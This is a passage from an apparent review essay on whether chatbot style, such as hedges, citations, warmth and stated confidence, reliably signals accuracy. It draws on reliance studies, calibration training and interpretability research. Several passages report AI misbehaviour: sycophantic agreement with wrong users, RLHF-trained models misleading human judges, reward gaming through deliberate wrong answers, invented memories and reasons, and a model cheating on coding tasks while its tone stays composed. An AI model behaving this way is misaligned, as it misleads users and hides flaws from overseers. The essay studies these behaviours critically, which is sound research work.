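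The participants' own answers did not improve even in this subset. They also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and across all the experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right on 33% of the questions and the model was right on 39%.

The design helps explain this. Each question had four options, and the model proposed the one it gave the highest probability, which is always at least 25%. If that probability is accurate, someone who knows nothing about the subject cannot expect to do better by switching to another option, however doubtful the model sounds. A warning is useful to readers who know something about the subject or can look it up.

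### Hedges and reliance

Outside such an experiment, a hedge can lead people to consult another source. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which people were more likely to check information themselves when the answer contained a phrase like "I'm not sure". It also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions.

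*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a result in which hedging lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of answers without improving accuracy. A hedge can put people off right answers as well as wrong ones, so people who accept fewer wrong answers have not necessarily become better judges.

How much this general caution reduces readers' accuracy depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a reader who rejects an answer gives the opposite one. A reader who accepts 90% of the answers, right and wrong alike, gets 74 correct: 72 from accepting right answers and 2 from rejecting wrong ones. If hedges scattered at random lower acceptance to 70%, the total falls to 62. With a model that is right half the time, the total is 50 at either acceptance rate. An experiment that uses a model with many errors will therefore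 understate the harm general caution would do with a more accurate one.

A chatbot can hedge without losing its users' trust. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* also cites Xu and colleagues, who found that appropriate expressions of uncertainty led to more trust and satisfaction and better performance than expressions that were too weak or too confident. If this holds in ordinary use, a developer that wants satisfied customers has some reason to make its model hedge accurately.

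### Citations that nobody opens

Citations can provide evidence, but a reader who never looks at them responds only to their presence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others saw links that the software had picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

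Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations added 0.39 points, and that this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Chance could easily produce the remaining gain of about 0.13 points in a sample of this size, so it is weak evidence for their conclusion that even random citations increased trust. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, so even the 0.39 is less certain than it looks.

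Participants checked citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers, by moving the mouse over a citation to reveal its web address. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Participants who checked tended to give lower ratings, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

The experiment recorded how much people said they trusted the answers, but not whether the answers were correct or whether anyone acted on them. Biswas and Lin cite research suggesting that access to sources can help people identify wrong answers, and other research in which citations increased trust even when they supported the answer weakly. Both can be true, because people have to read a source to catch an error with it, but citations can increase their trust even if they never read the source.

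### Whether errors teach readers to discount a style

Ding and colleagues expected people who uncovered a random citation to trust the chatbot's later answers less, but found no drop in trust. A strange web address only hints that something is wrong, though, and people may need to learn that an answer was false before they trust the chatbot less.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared people's reliance on a helpful assistant, an unhelpful one and one with a mixed record. When participants received feedback after each conversation, their reliance on the three assistants diverged as the feedback accumulated. A second experiment, with 144 psychology students, left out the feedback. The students moved 43 to 46 percentage points towards the assistant's position whatever its record, even though they reported that the helpful assistant was wrong less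 often than the others.

These results fit the prediction that readers adjust their trust only when they learn which answers were wrong. But the students were learning about one particular assistant, so the experiment does not show that people can learn to discount a feature, such as a confident tone, in another model's answers.

Past experience can also make people less careful. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant. In the third and last round, the experimenters gave some of them a deceptive assistant without telling them. Their accuracy fell to around 20% when they had not watched the relevant part of the video, but their confidence in their answers remained fairly stable.

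Frequent chatbot use does not seem to provide the missing feedback. In the embassy experiment, frequent chatbot users were less likely to pick the right building but more satisfied with the conversation. Frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, so this does not show that chatbots made them worse at the task.

In both *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who were more confident at the start were less likely to give way when the AI disagreed with them. Their confidence protects them from the AI's mistakes only if they were right to begin with. The traveller would lack this protection because he or she has no firm view about the passport rule.

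Readers could be more careful when they have something to lose than they were in these experiments. Participants usually earned a fixed fee and lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. The employers on Freelancer.com who learned to discount tailored letters were spending their own money, and a traveller with a flight booked has a good reason to look up the passport rule.

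## Training experiments: making false confidence costly

The best-studied effect of rewarding approval is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the traveller wrote "I think the rule is six months", a sycophantic model might answer "You're right" whatever the rule was, so its answer would be poor evidence about the rule.

### Sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even if it had also admitted every real mistake, an admission would have been only 1.02 times as likely after a wrong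 answer as after a correct one.

In another test, users asked about a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name, although they could identify the right poet when asked. Matching a user's wording can therefore lead an assistant to repeat the user's mistake.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the more helpful one. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of people's preference, though no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6%. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. When the researchers selected answers more strongly for a high score from the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

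Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a modest preference can grow during training. In their idealised model of RLHF, training multiplies the odds that an answer agrees with a false belief. The factor depends on how the rewards for answers that agree with the belief compare with those for answers that correct it, and on how strongly training favours high rewards. If a language model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training and the factor is 4, it will agree 50% of the time afterwards.

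They also used public reward models to score answers that agreed with a false belief and answers that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts that signalled a false belief, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they kept the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. A penalty for agreement could cancel the effect, but the trainer would have to know which beliefs were false.

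Agreement is often the right response, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore also recorded whether the user's claim warranted agreement. In three datasets of human preferences, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

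The collections differed sharply when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Members of the public voting in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators, who come from five countries, disfavoured it by 2.3 points. Whether human feedback rewards flattery therefore depends on who gives it and what the researchers ask them to judge.

### Wrong answers that people accept

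RLHF may also make errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. People had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten minutes for each program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong story answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

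Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and report serious faults in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models scored arguments about a story without being given the story. The model in training was given too little of the text to answer about 87% of the questions, so it could learn to sound persuasive but could hardly learn to be right.

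Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with one of the reward models, but provided the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer language model and made other changes, so they ran another test with the same changes but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text was the main obstacle to learning. They did not repeat the study with human judges. The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, though it may show what can happen when nothing in the reward depends on the facts.

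### Training for warmth

A developer can also train a style directly, by giving a model examples to imitate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote answers from real conversations in a warmer tone while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten answers.

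| Test | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35% on these tests, and warmth training raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief and 11.9 when they expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average.

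Fine-tuning on any new style might have caused errors, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same answers. Those models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that merely instructing two models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

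The researchers hypothesise that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and that models learn the two habits together. If so, warmth is a sign that a model is accommodating the user. But the experiment compares two versions of a model, so it does not show that a single model's warmer answers are wrong more often than its cooler ones. A user with one chatbot would need to know that.

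### What the Brier score charges for overconfidence

A *scoring rule* can make false confidence costly by grading a model's stated confidence along with its answer. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known rule in 1950. If a model states a confidence of *q*, its loss is (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and *q*² when it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected loss is

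*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

Multiplying out the squares gives *p* − 2*pq* + *q*², which is the same as

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The model's choice of *q* affects only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. Rules with this property are called *proper*.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but says it is 95% sure. Its expected loss is

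0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625.

If it said 60%, its expected loss would be

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

The difference, 0.1225, is the model's cost of deviation, and it equals the square of the exaggeration (0.35²). A model that is right 95% of the time can make the same statement with an expected loss of 0.0475 and no cost of deviation, so only the first model could lower its expected loss by stating something else.

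Grading by accuracy alone does not penalize a model for misstating its confidence. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 on average, whether it says it is 60% sure or 95% sure.

The Brier score has a loophole if nothing else counts. A model can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0%, and have no loss at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by subtracting the Brier loss from a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The expected reward is then

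*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

If a model reports its true chance of being right, *p*, its expected reward is *p*², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. When that chance is 60%, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model reports 60% and 0.2375 if it reports 95%. A deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0% gets a reward of zero.

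### Accuracy and calibration before and after

Damani and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on HotpotQA, where answering each question requires combining facts from two of the paragraphs supplied with it. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, which gave the model good reason to be less sure of some answers than others. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets, covering subjects such as general knowledge, science and mathematics.

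In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
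| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training for correctness alone made the model more accurate on HotpotQA, but its stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones at all. Also training on the Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. This fits signalling theory's prediction that penalising confident errors makes confidence more informative.

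The AUROC improved less than the calibration error. Much of the gain came from the model stating a more realistic level of confidence overall. In a second experiment, on mathematics, training with the Brier score cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67. A separate classifier that judged the answers of the model trained for correctness reached an AUROC of 0.78, which suggests that stated confidence still left out some of the available information.

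Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of writing more. They had asked the model trained with the Brier score to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, which took extra tokens. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis, its answers grew from 92 tokens to 224, but its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, when its answers took 113 tokens. As in Számadó and colleagues' laboratory game, the cost of producing the signal (here, the extra tokens) mattered much less than the cost of faking it (here, the penalty).

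### How the size of the penalty matters

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested what happens when the penalty is badly chosen. If it is twice the Brier loss, an honest model expects to earn

*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1),

which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.12 by trying, and nothing by answering wrongly on purpose with a confidence of 0%.

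The table shows how accurate a small Qwen model was on another modified version of HotpotQA after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier loss only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some models trained with rewards of this kind ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so a bad incentive does not always have much effect.

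Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that penalise overconfidence to different degrees without giving a model any reason to answer wrongly. A model that is right 60% of the time but states 95% confidence loses nothing when only correctness counts, 0.12 under the reward that Damani and colleagues used, and 0.48 under the strictest reward, which combines features of the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty. Under the strictest reward, a model that understates its confidence by the same amount loses only 0.10. Similarly, the car dealer's customers punish an overstated mileage more than an understated one.

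Across three models and several sets of questions, rewards that penalized overconfidence less tended to produce more of it. The exception was a model that often failed to follow the required format. This pattern is stronger evidence that the cost of deviation matters than a single comparison would be. However, on one set of mathematics problems, the strictest reward reduced accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%, even though wrong answers could not increase the model's reward.

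### When to say "I don't know"

A penalty can also teach a model when not to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a simple rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence above which the model should answer. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a probability *p* of being right expects to earn

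*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

by answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. At 60% it would lose 0.6 points on average, so it should say "I don't know". If wrong answers cost nothing, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state how confident a model should be before it answers, so that the model can adapt. A medical question might require 90% confidence and a pub quiz none. Whether the model answers is then informative about its confidence, but if the threshold is 75%, the rule does not distinguish an answer with a 76% chance of being right from one with a 99% chance.

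Tan and colleagues show that the threshold rule and the scoring rules are closely related. A model that states 80% confidence in effect answers under every threshold below 80% and declines under every threshold above it. Adding up the points over all thresholds, with more weight on the low ones, gives exactly the reward Damani and colleagues used.

### Training tone with a listener

Most answers don't state confidence as a percentage, so a user has to judge it from hedges, tone and detail. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simulated listener to train a model's use of these features. One model gave ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, the listener, decided whether to accept each response. Its input left out the answer itself, so it had to rely mainly on how the response sounded.

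The researchers then ranked the responses by what the listener did with them:

1. The listener accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one.
2. The listener rejected a right answer.
3. The listener accepted a wrong answer.

Training favoured higher-ranked responses. A confident tone raised the rank of a right answer and lowered the rank of a wrong one. Responses that persuaded the listener of something false ranked lowest.

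On average across the trained models, the AUROC of the listener's judgments rose by 20.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the calibration error fell by 7.8 points. Human annotators accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, while their acceptance of right answers did not fall significantly. The trained models hedged more when they were unsure, and used more detail and a more authoritative tone when they were right. Before training, models sometimes supported an answer with an invented memory, such as having seen a film in the cinema.

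This is some of the best evidence that stylistic features that take no effort to produce can become honest signals, because human readers made better decisions with them. However, the human test used only 100 trivia questions. The trained models also output "I don't know" more often when they were likely to be wrong, so part of the improvement came from withheld answers rather than from a better match between tone and accuracy.

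Several papers from 2026 build on Damani and colleagues' approach. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends it from a single answer to a distribution over possible answers, and *RL-ARC* also uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* replaces the written statement of confidence with a value that training can adjust directly. This may improve calibration, but the value is no longer part of the answer's style, and users benefit only if the chatbot displays it.

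### New subjects

Calibration carries over only partly to new subjects. The model trained with the Brier score on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21 on the other sets, and the one trained on mathematics had an error of 0.25 outside mathematics. Both figures are about half of what training for correctness alone produced, but a model whose confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 21 to 25 percentage points can still mislead users badly. On unfamiliar subjects, the model also gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

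Damani and colleagues tried to improve calibration further by showing the model 500 written analyses of uncertainty before training it on mathematics with the Brier score. This reduced the calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also reduced accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Training with a listener transferred better in the one test that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report. After training on TriviaQA, the models' truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose by 28 percentage points. Both sets consist of short factual questions, so the result is weak evidence about long advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, says that calibration rewards give models the correct incentive but don't guarantee calibration, and recommends testing calibration separately on new data.

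### Graders who make mistakes

All these methods need a way to mark each answer right or wrong. Damani and colleagues compared the model's answer with a stored one or used a program that checks mathematics. A grader could mark an answer about the three-month passport rule in the same way, but not advice about whether the trip is worth the worry. For such questions, developers usually have to rely on the judgment of people or other models.

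A scoring rule teaches a model to state its chance of being *marked* right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its graders pass every right answer and 41% of wrong ones, the lower of the two rates Wen and colleagues found before training. The model's answers then pass

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.41 = 76%

of the time, so it earns the most by saying it is 76% sure. If the same graders tested the model afterwards, it would appear perfectly calibrated.

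Automated graders can have their own biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then trained a small Llama model to satisfy them. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that a well-meant criterion can reward inappropriate agreement, but it doesn't show that most such criteria do.

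Chatbots also learn from approval, which neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues included in their rewards. Lovén and Tarkoma's analysis implies that a large enough bonus for sounding sure would outweigh the Brier score penalty. For the model that is right 60% of the time but says 95%, any bonus above 0.1225 would be enough. The calibration experiments don't show how large the penalty would have to be in a commercial chatbot.

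### What users can see

A user who reads "I'm 95% sure" cannot see how the chatbot was rewarded in training. Suppose two chatbots say this equally often, and the answers they say it about are correct 95% of the time for one and 60% for the other. A user who cannot tell which chatbot was trained better should expect such an answer to be correct about 78% of the time, which is too low for one chatbot and too high for the other. The developer of the better chatbot gets less credit than it deserves, like the Freelancer.com workers who still wrote their own letters.

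Published tests could help users tell justified confidence from false confidence, but common tests have mostly rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine graded answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a developer whose model declined to guess would have scored lower. If the benchmarks that developers already compete on had stated penalties for wrong answers, false confidence would lower the developer's score as well as the model's reward in training.

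## Studies of internal states: does style report what happens inside?

Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can test what a phrase such as "I'm 95% sure" depends on. The phrase could reflect a *functional* state, an internal condition that varies with the model's chance of being right and affects what it writes. In principle, it could also reflect a *felt* state, such as the feeling of being sure. A functional state does not require a felt one, since a car's fuel gauge responds to the fuel level without feeling anything. Nearly all the evidence concerns functional states.

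### Probes and interventions

For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, in a series of layers. The last layer determines the probabilities of the next token. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations. Researchers build a probe for correctness by having the model answer many questions, recording its activations at the same point in each answer, and marking the answers right or wrong. They then look for a weighted sum of the activations that separates right answers from wrong ones, and test it on new questions.

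A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the information affects the model's words. *Not One Belief* (2026) also warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations represent. For example, it might learn that the model usually answers questions about obscure people incorrectly.

An *intervention* changes the activations and checks whether the words change too. In *steering*, researchers take the average activations from cases of high stated confidence, subtract the average from cases of low stated confidence, and add the difference *v* while the model is running:

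new activations = old activations + α × *v*,

where α sets the strength. If stated confidence rises with α while the question stays the same, the words depend on that part of the activations.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used several interventions to study how Google's Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. The rating changed when they steered the model's activations at the line break just after the answer. When they copied the activations at that line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. These results suggest that the model forms an assessment as it finishes the answer and retrieves it when it writes the rating. If so, the rating is a report on an earlier internal state. It is only a moderate guide to accuracy, with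 an AUROC of 0.71.

### What the words leave out

Activations often predict correctness better than stated confidence does. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations from between the end of a model's reasoning and the start of its answer, using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. They then compared the probe with the model's stated confidence on 1,000 new questions from each of four datasets. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

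| Question set | Accuracy | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-Open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.81 on EntityQuestions. Most of its success came from distinguishing questions the model could answer from questions it could not. Among several answers to the same question, some right and some wrong, its AUROC was only 0.65. Such a probe might show that a model cannot reliably answer questions about border rules, but it would help much less in choosing between "three months" and "six months".

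The same gap appears in forecasting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that predicts events. When the model stated a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time. A probe of the model's internal states had about half the calibration error of the stated probabilities.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They tested 12 fairly small models on multiple-choice questions and compared a readout of the activations with the probabilities the model gave to the options. On three sets of knowledge questions, the probabilities did better in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26 percentage points. The readout did better only on TruthfulQA, in 11 of the 12 models.

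The two results are compatible, because Armstrong and colleagues did not test stated confidence. A model's output probabilities may already contain most of what a probe can find, while the phrases it uses to express confidence leave much of it out, and most chatbot users see only those phrases.

### Confidence as commitment

Stated confidence may be a better guide to what a model will do than to whether it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes an experiment in which models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, verbal ratings such as "almost certain" predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the answer probabilities. The ratings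 predicted the later choice better, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher than for correctness. The probabilities did not consistently predict one better than the other.

This could happen even if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, provided the model withheld answers with low ratings. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the rating that the answer probabilities explained. The remainder still predicted the model's choice but hardly predicted correctness.

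The rating may therefore be a fairly honest signal of a quality that matters less to the user. The traveller could infer from "I'm fairly confident" that the model is likely to stand by the three-month rule. Some of the agreement between the rating and the choice could arise because one model produces both in response to the same answer. A habit of sounding sure about certain kinds of answer would affect both.

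Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, probed the activations of small open models. One probe predicted how often a model answered a question correctly, and another predicted the confidence it stated. The two probes relied on directions in the activations that were almost at right angles. Steering along the confidence direction moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on TriviaQA from 18% to 88%, in a test where the model rated itself without answering. The angle does not prove that accuracy and stated confidence are unrelated inside the model, because activations along the two directions can still rise and fall together from question to question.

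Hedging is also only loosely related to internal uncertainty. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, measured internal uncertainty by asking each question repeatedly and grouping the answers by meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this measure and the doubt expressed in the wording was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure may exaggerate the mismatch because the model declined to answer 43% of those questions. Repeated refusals sound very doubtful, but they all mean the same thing, so the measured uncertainty is low.

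Ji and colleagues then found a direction that controls hedging and steered the model along it to make its wording better match the measured uncertainty. Averaged over the three sets, Llama's confident wrong answers fell from 32% to 22% of its responses, and its correct answers fell by about 2 percentage points. Refusals rose from 19% to 28%, so much of the improvement came from the model declining to answer.

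Even if a model reported its internal confidence perfectly, many errors would go undetected. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews measures of confidence on factual questions and finds AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation of a model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%, cutting the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. The paper proposes that a hedge should instead indicate whether the model would give a conflicting answer if asked again. Such a hedge would be an honest signal of the model's internal state, but an answer without one could still be wrong.

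### Injected concepts

Another way to test a model's reports is to create an internal state and see whether the model reports it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) describes such experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. To find the activation pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern while the model was processing the question and replying.

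Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

In this test, a report of an injection is strong evidence that one took place, but a denial is only weak evidence against it. If half the trials contain an injection and every failure is a denial, a denial lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%. The reports also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

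In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically called the word an accident. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls the share of replies that disown the word the "apology rate". When Lindsey added the pattern for bread to the activations from before the inserted word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the word had no similar effect. The apologies therefore depended on both the visible text and an internal record of what the model had been about to write. The made-up reasons are grounds for distrusting the rest of such a reply.

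### Replications and criticisms

Open models can also detect injections, but they are poor at naming what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main test with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of usable replies and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". The models seemed to detect something unusual without identifying it.

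Some injections also made Qwen agree with strange claims. At one setting, it reported in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think the detection is real, because at the layers they considered most reliable, Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than anything else they asked about.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned what the models were detecting. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a particular concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these trials as injections too. The models still could not reliably distinguish the two when the researchers offered both as options. The reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd.

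Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models Lindsey used, and they do not conclude that language models cannot introspect. They argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its own states, not just be affected by them. Signalling theory requires less, because a hedge could indicate internal uncertainty without representing it.

Training strongly affects these reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection is strongest when a model is acting as the assistant it became in later training. They also cite work by Rivera and Africa in which further training raised detection to as much as 95.5%. A model may therefore fail to report a state because of how it was trained rather than because it lacks access to that state.

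### Emotion-like patterns and tone

Language models also have internal patterns that correspond to emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous.

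A model's internal patterns can affect what it does without showing in its tone. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. Weakening the "calm" pattern led to more cheating, with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the text stayed composed and methodical, so a reader who relied on tone would have missed the problem.

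The patterns also track whichever emotion matters for the text at hand, even if it does not concern the assistant. For example, the "desperate" pattern became active when the model read a company executive's pleading emails. Developers could further weaken the link between pattern and tone by rewarding calm language. Anthropic warns that such training might hide the patterns without removing them.

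*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares these findings with research on human emotion and finds only partial support for calling the patterns functional emotions. Human emotions have variable neural signatures, while the patterns in Claude are consistent and discrete. The patterns also influence output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. This criticism is about what to call the patterns, not whether they affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything.

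### What an apology requires

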